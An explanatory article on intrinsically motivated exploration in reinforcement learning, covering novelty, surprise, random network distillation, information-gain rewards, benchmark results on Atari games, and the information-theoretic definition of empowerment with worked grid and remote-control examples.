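# Empowerment and intrinsically motivated exploration in learning agents

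## Why a learning agent may need a reward for exploring

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical score called the reward. The designer usually writes the reward to describe a task, such as winning a game or walking to a door. Intrinsically motivated exploration adds a second reward that depends on the agent's own experience instead of the task, for example on whether it has just seen something new. Empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choices can influence what it later observes, can serve as this second reward.

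### A maze with one reward

For example, an agent might have to find its way out of a maze on a grid. The cell it occupies is its *state*. At each step it picks one of four *actions*: up, down, left or right. The exit is 20 moves from the start. Reaching it gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. Any wrong move drops the agent into a pit and ends the attempt, so only one sequence of 20 moves leads out.

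A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An untrained agent might give every move a probability of one quarter everywhere, while a trained one would give the correct move in each cell a probability close to 1. What the agent tries to increase is the *return*, the discounted sum of its rewards over time. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

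G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9 the exit is worth 1 from the last cell before it and 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135, from the start. At γ = 0.99 it is worth about 0.83 from the start.

Reinforcement learning can handle a long delay before the reward. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes the usual method, in which the agent learns to predict its return and a rise in the prediction then acts as a reward. Once the agent has escaped a few times, the cell next to the exit acquires a high prediction, then the cell before that, and so on back to the start. But this process can't begin until the agent has reached the exit at least once, because every reward it has received until then is zero.

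### How random exploration fails

With the untrained policy, the agent gets all 20 moves right with probability (1/4)²⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. A simulator running a thousand attempts a second would take about 35 years on average to produce the first success, and each extra move in the path would multiply the wait by four.

The length of the path alone does not explain why the maze is hopeless for a random agent. In a straight corridor of the same length, with a wall behind the starting cell and no pits, a wrong move only wastes time, and a random agent reaches the exit after 840 moves on average. An agent with a good memory can get out even with the pits. If it repeats the moves it knows to be safe and tries something new only at the first cell where it doesn't know the safe move, it falls into a pit 1.5 times per cell on average and gets out on about the 31st attempt. The maze is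 therefore hopeless only for an agent that ignores what it has already tried when it explores.

There are standard versions of this problem. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a "combination lock", a chain of states in which the good action moves the agent forward and the bad action ends the attempt. If an agent usually takes the action it currently rates best and occasionally takes a random one, the reward it misses grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Another version is DeepSea, an N by N grid with two actions and a treasure in the far corner. According to *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), random actions find the treasure with probability 2⁻ᴺ per attempt. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calculates that an agent which always uses what it has learned about the right action needs (N + 1)/2 attempts on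 average. For N = 20, random actions need about a million attempts on average, compared with ten or eleven for this agent.

Language models have the same problem when they are rewarded only for a correct final result. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an effort to train a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. The training method compares several attempts at the same bug and strengthens whatever the better attempts did. When every attempt scores zero, the model learns nothing from that bug. When the run stopped, only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. Other factors may have contributed, since the training set held only about 280 bugs and a single final score had to cover around ten separate commands. But the problem doesn't depend on this example. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training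 of Language Models* (2026) observes that if a model gives the right answer almost no probability, it may never produce that answer and so never receive a learning signal.

### Adding a second reward

The designer could score the agent on its distance from the exit, which would give it something to learn from at every step. But the designer would have to know where the exit is, and the score would be misleading if the path to the exit first led away from it. The designer could instead leave the task reward unchanged and add a separate reward for exploring.

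*Extrinsic reward* is the reward that defines the task the designer wants done. In the maze it is the 1 at the exit. *Intrinsic reward* is a reward that a program computes from the agent's own experience, such as a bonus for entering a cell that the agent has rarely visited, or for an observation that it failed to predict. The usual combination, which *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, is a sum:

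total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

Suppose the intrinsic reward is a bonus for entering new cells. An attempt that ends at the ninth cell scores higher than one that ends at the third, so the agent has something to learn from long before it finds the exit. The learning algorithm needs no change because, as Barto stresses, it works the same way wherever the reward comes from.

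The coefficient β (beta), which is zero or positive, sets the balance between the two rewards. At β = 0, only the task reward counts. If β is too high, the agent can neglect the task. Suppose the starting cell has a fifth action, waiting, and each wait earns a badly chosen intrinsic reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, waiting forever has a return of 10β, while walking straight to the exit has a return of 0.135. If β is above 0.0135, the best policy under the total reward is never to leave the starting cell. Designers usually choose β by hand and keep it fixed.

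*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) instead weights the intrinsic reward by λ and the extrinsic reward by 1 − λ. This matches the sum above with β = λ/(1 − λ), apart from an overall scale that doesn't affect which policy is best.

Barto doubts that a sharp line separates extrinsic from intrinsic reward in animals, since all of an animal's reward signals arise inside its body. He prefers to speak of a continuum, from behaviour directly linked to survival, such as eating, to behaviour whose link is indirect and uncertain, such as play. For an artificial agent, a workable test for intrinsic reward is whether the designer could write it without knowing the task. A bonus for visiting new cells passes this test, but a score for distance to the exit fails because the designer must know that the agent's task is to reach the exit.

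### Entropy and mutual information

Many intrinsic rewards, and empowerment in particular, rest on two quantities from information theory. *Entropy* measures uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. For an outcome X whose possible values have probabilities p,

H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. The random agent in the maze chooses among four equally likely moves, so each move has 2 bits of entropy and the 20-move path has 40. The agent's chance of escape is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in 10¹², as before.

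*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Let X be the position of a light switch, up or down with equal probability, and Y the state of a lamp. If the switch works, the lamp has an entropy of 1 bit, the switch position determines its state, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp follows the switch 90% of the time, whichever way the switch points, the mutual information is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. If the lamp is disconnected from the switch and flickers on and off at random, it is as unpredictable as a lamp can be, with an entropy of 1 bit, but the switch neither predicts nor controls it, so the mutual information is 0.

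Mutual information depends on how people use the switch as well as on the wiring. If the switch stays up all day, the lamp stays on, so there is no uncertainty about the lamp to remove and the mutual information is 0, even though the switch works perfectly. The measure is also symmetric, because an observer learns as much about the switch from the lamp as about the lamp from the switch. The observer therefore cannot tell from mutual information alone which one controls the other.

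### Where these rewards came from

The idea of a reward for exploring came first from psychology. Clark Hull's theory, influential in the mid-twentieth century, held that animals learn behaviours that reduce a bodily need such as hunger, or that they have come to associate with such relief. Barto recounts findings that did not fit this theory. Under certain conditions, hungry rats would explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and the rhesus monkeys in Harry Harlow's 1950 experiments worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no external reward. Robert White argued in 1959 that exploration and play build *competence*, the ability to deal effectively with one's environment. Daniel Berlyne proposed that moderate amounts of novelty, surprise and complexity make a situation attractive.

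Schmidhuber (2010) dates his first curiosity reward to 1990. It was proportional to the prediction errors of a world model that the agent was learning. An agent with this reward can get stuck on random events, because its predictions of them keep being wrong. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, therefore rewarded the *change* in the reliability of the predictions, and added this to any external reward. He tested the system in a two-dimensional world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the agent concentrated on the states where it could still improve. This is weak evidence for such a general method, since he tested it in only one small artificial world and compared it only with random search.

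In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single quantity that could rank situations for any organism, so that nobody would have to design a separate measure for every species and task. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to a player. Because several actions may have the same result, Klyubin and his colleagues defined empowerment as how many bits of information an agent's actions could carry into its later sensor readings, rather than as the number of actions available.

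### Three aims that are easy to confuse

People who add an intrinsic reward may want the agent to find the task reward sooner, to learn how its world works, or to keep many options open. An agent can achieve one of these aims while failing at the others.

An agent that explores only to find the task reward sooner has no reason to keep exploring if it happens to find the exit on its first attempt. Such exploration may not even need an intrinsic reward. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, run a group of copies of the agent that act at random. Whenever some copies fail, the method restarts them from the saved position of the most successful survivor, breaking ties in favour of the least familiar position. They report finding high-reward paths with about a tenth of the interactions that standard intrinsic-reward methods need, on problems that include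 *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game known for its rare rewards. The method requires a simulator that can jump back to a saved position, which a physical robot cannot do. It still measures novelty, but uses it to choose where to search rather than to train a policy.

Learning how the world works is different from finding task reward. Schmidhuber's 1991 experiment measured the accuracy of the agent's model and did not test whether the agent found task reward sooner. An agent can also try many things and learn little. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of agents that run on language models. Asked to investigate a new material, such an agent might generate varied hypotheses and test them in arbitrary order. A curious agent, in the paper's sense, would predict the outcome of each experiment under competing hypotheses, run the one it expects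 to learn most from, then update its hypotheses and carry the result forward. Schmidhuber is a co-author, and the paper proposes a definition rather than an experiment, so a reader may fairly dispute its use of the word "curiosity", though producing varied attempts is still different from improving a model. The paper also leaves open whether a language model could do some of this updating within its context, without any change to its parameters.

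An agent rewarded only for keeping many options open might do neither of these things. Reaching the exit ends the attempt and leaves the agent with no moves. If the maze had a junction with several safe corridors, the agent would do best to stay near it, even if it had a perfect map and knew where the exit was.

Surveys classify intrinsic motivations slightly differently. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, separates rewards for learning about the environment from rewards for reaching new goals and mastering skills, while Yu and colleagues list exploration and empowerment as separate motives. A disagreement about which aim is basic underlies these classifications. Barto attributes to Schmidhuber the view that intrinsic motivation exists to improve predictions. Barto thinks that control came first in the evolution of cognition and that prediction is useful because it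 serves control. For example, people can't change the weather, but a forecast lets them cancel a picnic. He concedes that the question is unresolved. His view affects how one would judge an agent, because broad competence shows only across a range of tasks, and success in a single maze is weak evidence of it.

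## Rewards for novelty, surprise and learning

An agent needs some record of its past to tell whether an experience is new. The record may be a table of visited states, a model that predicts the next observation, or a set of beliefs about how the world works. Which record it uses affects what the agent seeks out and where it gets stuck.

### Counting visits

The simplest record is a table of N, the number of times the agent has entered each state. The usual bonus is 1/√N, which is 1 on the first visit to a state, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. An agent with this bonus tends to move towards the states it has visited least. But the bonus shrinks slowly, so the bonuses for the first hundred visits to an empty cell total about 18.6, even if the agent learned everything about the cell on the first visit.

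A table is useless for a video game in which most screens appear only once, because every count stays at 1. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. They used a density model, which gives each screen a probability that depends on how much it resembles the screens the agent has already seen. Suppose the model gives a screen the probability ρ, and would give it a higher probability ρ′ after training on that screen once more. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, give a formula for the pseudo-count that works out as

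N̂ ≈ 1 / (ρ′/ρ − 1)

with a reward of 1/√N̂. If one more look raises the probability from 0.0100 to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is 100 and the bonus is 0.1. If it doubles the probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the pseudo-count is 1 and so is the bonus. A screen that the agent has never seen can have a high pseudo-count if it looks like many others. This lets the method work on large problems, but it can also hide something important, since a small key on a familiar background may hardly change the picture.

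Yuan adds that novelty bonuses vanish as the agent gains experience. An agent can use up the bonus for a room before it has learned to cross the room.

### Spreading visits evenly

A designer can instead reward the agent for dividing its time evenly among states. If d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, the entropy of its visits is

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log₂ d(s)

In a building with four rooms, an agent that never leaves one room has a visitation entropy of 0 bits. An agent that spends 70% of its time in one room and 10% in each of the others has an entropy of about 1.36 bits, and an even split gives 2 bits. The designer can turn this into a per-step reward of −log₂ d(s), where d(s) is the fraction of time the agent spends in room s. In the 70/10/10/10 case, the reward is about 0.5 bits in the most visited room and 3.3 bits in each of the others. With an even split, the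 reward is 2 bits in every room for as long as the agent keeps moving around. Unlike the count bonus, this reward does not vanish with experience.

In large environments the agent can't tabulate d(s) and has to estimate it. Active Pre-training, one of the comparison methods in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026), converts each observation into a vector. It rewards the agent when that vector is far from its nearest neighbours among past observations. The result depends heavily on which differences between observations the vectors preserve.

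Visiting every state equally often is also a poor goal when most states are dull. In a building with one workshop and 99 identical empty offices, an agent that maximises the entropy of the states it visits spends 99% of its time in the offices.

### Paying for wrong predictions

An agent with a model of its world can compare what it predicted with what happened. The *surprise* reward is

−log₂ p(next state | current state, action)

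where p is the probability that the model gave to the state that actually followed. An event to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 pays 3 bits, and a certain event pays nothing. In a world without randomness this works well, because the model's errors mark the places where it still has something to learn.

When observations are images, most of a model's capacity can go to predicting irrelevant pixels. The *intrinsic curiosity module* (ICM), introduced in 2017, instead measures the error in predicting a compressed description of the image. One network compresses the images before and after a step, and another predicts from the two descriptions which action the agent took. Training these two together favours details that help identify the action, so the descriptions can omit others, such as clouds drifting past a window. A third network predicts the next description from the current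 one and the action, and the reward is the squared error of that prediction.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the agent something else to predict. They took a neural network f with random weights and never trained it. A second network, the predictor f̂, learns to reproduce f's output on the observations that the agent meets. The reward for an observation x is

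‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The output of f has no meaning of its own, but the predictor becomes accurate on images like those it has trained on and stays inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. If the predictor learned to copy f perfectly everywhere, the bonus would disappear even in unvisited places. Burda and colleagues tested for this by training the predictor on many handwritten zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new examples of that digit fell as it trained on more of them, so it had not generalised well enough to erase the signal.

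Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong. The agent may have seen too few similar cases, the outcome may be random, the model may lack information or capacity, or training may have failed to find the best model. Only a shortage of similar cases is a good reason to explore. Random network distillation (RND) removes errors caused by randomness and lack of capacity, because the target network f always gives the same output for the same image and the designer can choose a predictor that can represent f.

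### A coin on a screen

Suppose a screen in the agent's world shows a new coin toss at every step. The agent doesn't know whether the coin is fair or has two heads, and at first gives each possibility a probability of one half. It therefore expects heads with probability 0.75.

The coin is in fact fair. Once a tail has appeared, the agent assigns heads and tails a probability of one half each, so every later toss has a surprise of −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted surprise from watching the screen forever totals 100 bits. In the maze with the exit 20 moves away, the task reward had a discounted value of about 0.83 at the start, so a screen in the starting cell would keep the agent there for any β above about 0.008. This is the *noisy-TV problem*, in which an agent rewarded for surprise stays with a source of pure randomness.

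*Information gain* pays only for changes in the agent's beliefs. Let θ stand for the unknown rules of the environment, here the type of coin, and h for the agent's history. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, define the expected gain from the next state s as I(s; θ | h), the mutual information between that state and the rules, given the history. They prove that, for an agent with accurate probabilities,

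expected surprise = information gain + remaining randomness

For the first toss, the expected surprise is 0.81 bits. The toss has 1 bit of randomness if the coin is fair and none if it has two heads, for an average of 0.5 bits. The remaining 0.31 bits are the expected information gain, which falls to zero after the first tail because the agent then knows the coin is fair. Over all tosses, the agent can expect to gain at most 1 bit, its initial uncertainty about the coin, whereas the total surprise reward has no such limit.

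*Learning progress* asks how much an observation improved the model:

log₂ p_after(s) − log₂ p_before(s)

If the first toss is tails, the model's probability of tails rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the reward is 1 bit. If it is heads, the probability of heads rises from 0.75 to about 0.83, and the reward is 0.15 bits. Once the agent knows that the coin is fair, another toss doesn't change the model, so the reward is zero. An agent with this reward moves on from both what it has mastered and what it can't learn. It may also give up on a hard skill too soon, because practice often brings no improvement at first.

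The table gives what each type of reward pays for a further toss once the agent knows the coin is fair.

| Reward | Pay for a further toss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count, 1/√N | About 0.14 after 100 tosses, then less | The agent has seen each face about 50 times |
| State entropy, if the agent stays at the screen | 1 bit, for ever | Heads and tails count as two states |
| Surprise | 1 bit, for ever | The model can't predict the toss |
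| Random network distillation | Falls towards 0 | The predictor learns f's output for both faces |
| Information gain | 0 | The toss changes no belief |
| Learning progress | 0 | The model already has the right odds |

The intrinsic curiosity module ignores the coin when the agent cannot influence it. But if a button triggers each toss, a change on the screen is evidence that the agent pressed the button. Including the coin in the compressed description then becomes useful, and the module rewards the agent for prediction errors that learning cannot remove. Elmoznino and colleagues note that such methods remain sensitive to randomness caused by the agent's own actions.

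Television static is a harder case for novelty rewards than a coin flip, because its images never repeat. Each image has a count of 1, so a reward based on exact counts never shrinks. Random network distillation avoids this problem only if its predictor can generalise from one image of static to the next.

### Why information gain is hard to compute

Information gain looks like the best of these rewards, and Elmoznino and colleagues treat it as the ideal. However, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that even some information-gain rewards can favour an agent that learns less than it could have. Exact information gain is also hard to calculate for large models. With the coin, the agent has two hypotheses and can update their probabilities by hand. With a neural network as the model, each setting of the weights is a separate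 hypothesis, and the agent would need a probability for every setting before and after each observation. A toy network with 1,000 weights that can only be 0 or 1 has about 10³⁰¹ settings, and real networks have millions or billions of weights that vary continuously.

A substitute that takes less computation is to train several models and reward the agent where their predictions disagree, which Yu and colleagues list among the exploration rewards. Models that have all seen enough tosses of a fair coin agree that the odds are even, so their disagreement disappears even though the tosses remain random. However, a handful of models is a small sample of the hypotheses that fit the data, and models with similar training may agree and still be wrong.

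Rewarding learning progress avoids the list of hypotheses, but the agent has to test its model, update it and test it again, which Burda and colleagues consider too computationally demanding to scale easily. Ordinary training also creates false progress. Suppose a network that correctly gives heads a probability of 0.50 sees a head and, after one update, gives heads 0.51. Its prediction of that same toss has improved by about 0.03 bits, although it has learned nothing true about the coin. The next tail pushes the probability back down and again counts as progress. The agent can reduce this effect by using smaller updates or by measuring improvement on other data.

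### Montezuma's Revenge

Exploration researchers have long tested these rewards on Atari games, especially *Montezuma's Revenge*, whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. According to Burda and colleagues, an agent acting at random needs several hundred thousand steps on average to pick up the key in the first room, and several million to leave the room.

From 60 available games, Bellemare and colleagues chose five in which taking occasional random actions is a poor way to explore. They trained agents with and without the pseudo-count bonus and averaged five runs of each. The bonus helped most on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Venture*. The best run with the bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* scored 6,600, and the agent explored 15 rooms.

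In 2018 Burda and colleagues tested random network distillation on six hard games. All their agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO). One had no bonus, one had the distillation bonus, and one had a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation. Most experiments ran 128 copies of the game in parallel for a total of about two billion frames. The final average scores were as follows:

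| Game | No bonus | Next-observation error | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

As far as its inventors knew, the method was the first to beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge* without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. But the bonus made a large difference on only three of the six games, and on *Private Eye* the agent still scored about an eighth of the human average.

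The score of 400 on *Montezuma's Revenge* reflects a form of the noisy-TV problem in which the randomness comes from the game's controls. The researchers used a version of the game that sometimes repeats the previous action at random, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. An agent at the border between two rooms therefore can't know which room it will see next. The agent with the next-observation bonus ended up moving back and forth across the border, where its predictions kept failing.

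Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, with no game score. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. The researchers let the intrinsic return continue into the next game, because an agent that lost all future novelty at "game over" would avoid every risky jump, even one towards a new room. They stopped the return from the game score at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. The agent therefore needs separate predictions of the two returns, which it adds together when it chooses what to do.

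After collecting all the points it had learned to get, the agent often began interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

It also failed at long-range planning. The first level has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys and give up the immediate reward for opening nearer doors. The bonus for saving keys was too small, and the agent found this strategy only rarely, by luck.

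### What the re-tests found

Papers on new bonuses often changed the learning algorithm and the length of training along with the bonus. Taïga and colleagues varied only the bonus, adding each one to the same agent, Rainbow, and training it for 200 million frames. They tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* and compared the results with ε-greedy exploration, the occasional random actions that fail on the combination lock.

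The bonuses clearly helped on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Agents with a bonus consistently reached 2,500 points, and the 2016 pseudo-count method reached 5,000, as good as any newer method. But on five of six hard games, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy exploration, which scored much higher on *Gravitar*. On easy games, the pseudo-count agent did worse than ε-greedy on every game except *Seaquest*, while RND and the intrinsic curiosity module matched ε-greedy. The paper's summary that bonuses typically hurt on easy games therefore applies mostly to pseudo-counts. The conference version, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), suggested that recent gains on *Montezuma's Revenge* might come more from changes in architecture than from better exploration.

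This does not overturn the 2018 result. Burda and colleagues compared agents that shared an algorithm, so architecture can't explain the gap between 2,497 and 8,152. Taïga and colleagues also trained for about a tenth as long and, as they acknowledge, left out techniques critical to RND's performance. Their stronger point is that a bonus's success on the one famous game it was tuned on is weak evidence that it will work on another, and that a bonus mostly distracts the agent when the task reward is easy to find.

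*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) gives a reason why results vary so much. It compared the RND bonus, which measures novelty over all of training, with the E3B bonus, which measures it within a single attempt. RND did well on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which always begins in the same place, and poorly in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces where the agent enters a different building in each attempt. E3B did the reverse. This makes sense because a memory that resets after each attempt makes the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* look new every time, while in a new building the agent needs to know where it has been since it entered. Multiplying the two bonuses gave more reliable results across both, though not always the best on each.

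*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a new bonus on six Atari games and found it consistently better than one established method, but concluded that it is hard to tell exactly why an agent performs as it does in such games.

### Rewards that resist noise

Elmoznino and colleagues wanted to measure learning without retraining a network after every observation, so they used *in-context learning*, in which a large sequence model picks up a pattern from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. They trained such a model on many related environments, froze it, and used its predictions to reward a separate policy. Their new reward measures how much better the model predicts the rest of an attempt when its input includes a given observation than when that observation is masked. A toss of a coin already known to be fair doesn't help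 predict later tosses, so it earns no reward.

The method has a proven limit. In general environments, no reward built from a finite number of the model's predictions can equal information gain in every case. One difficulty is that an observation can improve the next prediction without teaching the agent any rule. For example, an agent that already knows exactly how balls move can still predict a ball's next position better after seeing where it is now. This difficulty disappears when each trial is a separate experiment whose outcome depends on the chosen action and the unknown rules, but not on earlier trials. In that setting, the new reward approaches information gain as the number of trials grows.

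They tested three separate-trial problems. In one, the agent chose where to measure an unknown function, and measurements were noisier in some regions than in others. As training on surprise raised the surprise reward, the measurements became less useful, and the final policy did far worse than a random one. Training on the new reward or on learning progress worked as well as training on the accuracy of the final estimate. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, training on surprise did nearly as well as possible until they added a colour that gave random feedback, after which it did worse than random guessing.

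These were small, controlled problems, and the model had trained on environments from the same family, so the results don't yet show that the method works in an unfamiliar world. Elmoznino and colleagues also mention the narrower open problem of learning a compressed description of observations in which surprise is robust to noise.

C-TeC, a method by Mohamed and colleagues, trains two networks to match a state and action with a state reached some steps later in the same attempt. The networks learn to give matching pairs similar vectors and mismatched pairs different ones. The reward is the distance between a matching pair's vectors, so it is high when the agent's current state and action are poor predictors of where it will end up. Noise drawn afresh at every step doesn't help with the matching, so training does not favour encoding it. Mohamed and colleagues report that a noisy television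 did not change the method's performance.

In simulated robot tasks with no task reward, C-TeC reached more distinct positions than RND, the intrinsic curiosity module and Active Pre-training. With C-TeC, a simulated humanoid learned to escape a U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall. Compared with ETD, a 2025 method that rewards distance in time from earlier states, C-TeC did about as well in an ant maze, better in the humanoid maze and a survival game, and worse at moving objects with a robot arm. Reaching many positions is not the same as completing a task, and Mohamed and colleagues leave combining C-TeC with task rewards to future work.

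This reward is at odds with empowerment. If the networks were perfect, the average reward would be the negative of the mutual information that the agent's present situation and action share with its later state. Empowerment is high when actions carry much information about later states, so an agent seeking unpredictable futures may avoid the places where it has most control.

### Bonuses for language models

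A language model that fails every attempt at a problem learns nothing from the task reward, as in the SWE-bench run described earlier. A bonus could in principle help, because the training method could compare failed attempts that earned different bonuses, but the simplest bonuses would not work. Almost every long answer is unique, so a bonus based on literal counts would be the same for almost all of them. A reward for surprising text would be worse. Choosing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments yields about 15.6 bits of surprise per choice, so the model would do best by writing gibberish, which is the noisy-television problem with the model itself producing the noise.

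Counting something coarser, such as which file an attempted bug fix changes, would avoid both problems, but the designer would have to decide which differences matter. Alternatively, a frozen language model could use in-context learning to serve as the predictor for measuring how much can be learned from each result. Elmoznino and colleagues raise this possibility but warn that large general-purpose models often give poorly calibrated probabilities. A predictor trained on randomly collected data may also become unreliable on the unusual data that a curious policy collects.

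## Empowerment as a measure of control over the future

Unlike rewards for novelty, surprise and learning, which depend on what an agent has already experienced, empowerment depends on what the agent could do next. A place can therefore keep its full value however often the agent visits it.

### The 2005 definition

In information theory, a *channel* is anything that carries a signal. A sender chooses an input X, a receiver gets an output Y, and the probabilities p(y | x) of each output for each input describe the channel completely. The number of bits that get through also depends on how often the sender chooses each input, so a light switch that stays up all day transmits no information. *Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information between X and Y that any choice of input probabilities can achieve, so it depends only on the channel. A working light switch has a capacity of 1 bit,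 even if people rarely use it.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), treated an agent's actions as the input and its later sensor reading as the output. The empowerment of a state s is then

E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

The agent starts in s and carries out n actions, A₁ to Aₙ, and Sₙ is its sensor reading after the last action. The number n is the *horizon*. In this version the agent chooses the whole sequence before it starts and can't change it partway through. The mutual information I is the number of bits that the final reading provides about the sequence, and empowerment is the maximum of I over all the probabilities that the agent could assign to the possible sequences. If every sequence leads to the same reading, empowerment is zero.

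Empowerment is a maximum over action probabilities, so it depends on the state and not on how the agent usually acts. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) give the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state while the last leads to another. If the agent chose evenly among its actions, the outcome would nearly always be the same and carry only about 0.08 bits of information. Choosing the last action half the time raises this to 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes.

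Unlike mutual information, capacity also has a direction, because computing it assumes that the sender sets the input freely. A barometer needle helps predict the weather, but an agent that turns the needle by hand does not change the weather, so the agent's empowerment over the weather is zero.

### A grid without noise

In one simple example, an agent on a 5-by-5 grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. If it moves into the outer wall, the agent stays in place, and its sensor reports which cell it occupies. Nothing is random, so the starting cell and the sequence of actions determine the final cell, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the final cell. This entropy is largest when every reachable cell is equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach.

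| Starting cell | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |
| Middle of an edge | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 19 cells, 4.25 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 15 cells, 3.91 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |

Even here, choosing all sequences with equal probability does not give the maximum. Five of the 25 two-step sequences from the centre end where they began (staying twice, or moving out and back in any of four directions). The agent would therefore end in the centre more often than in any other cell, and the final cell would carry 3.54 bits instead of 3.70.

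In *Empowerment – an Introduction*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that an agent seeking empowerment uses the action probabilities that achieve the maximum only to calculate how it could affect the world, not to choose its actions. The agent usually computes the empowerment of every state one step away and moves to the state with the highest value. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes this rule for a four-room grid. With a two-step horizon, an agent in the corner would walk to the centre, the only cell from which it can reach 13 cells (counting the centre itself), and stay there.

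### A remote control that only half works

Noise makes the calculation harder. Suppose a television has two channels and is showing channel 1. Pressing a button on the remote sets it to one of the two channels at random, and doing nothing leaves the channel unchanged. The agent can therefore guarantee channel 1 but can get channel 2 only by chance.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses empowerment as the variety of the outcomes minus their unpredictability once the action is known. If the agent presses the remote half the time, the television ends up on channel 2 a quarter of the time, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Pressing leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the channel and not pressing leaves none, for an average of 0.5 bits. The difference is 0.311 bits. If the agent always pressed, the variety and the unpredictability would both be 1 bit, and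 the outcome would carry no information about the action.

The best probability of pressing is 40%, which gives 0.722 − 0.400 = 0.322 bits. Channel 2 appears only if the agent pressed, but channel 1 is ambiguous. Pressing slightly less often helps because it makes channel 1 better evidence that the agent left the remote alone.

With two actions, trial and error would find the 40%. For larger problems the standard method is the *Blahut-Arimoto algorithm*, published in 1972, which improves the action probabilities in rounds:

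1. Start with equal probabilities. Other starting values also work, but none may be zero, because the algorithm can't raise a zero.
2. Work out the overall probability p(s) of each outcome under the current action probabilities.
3. Give each action a the score d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)], which is high if its outcomes stand out from the overall mix.
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
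5. Repeat from step 2 until the values stop changing.

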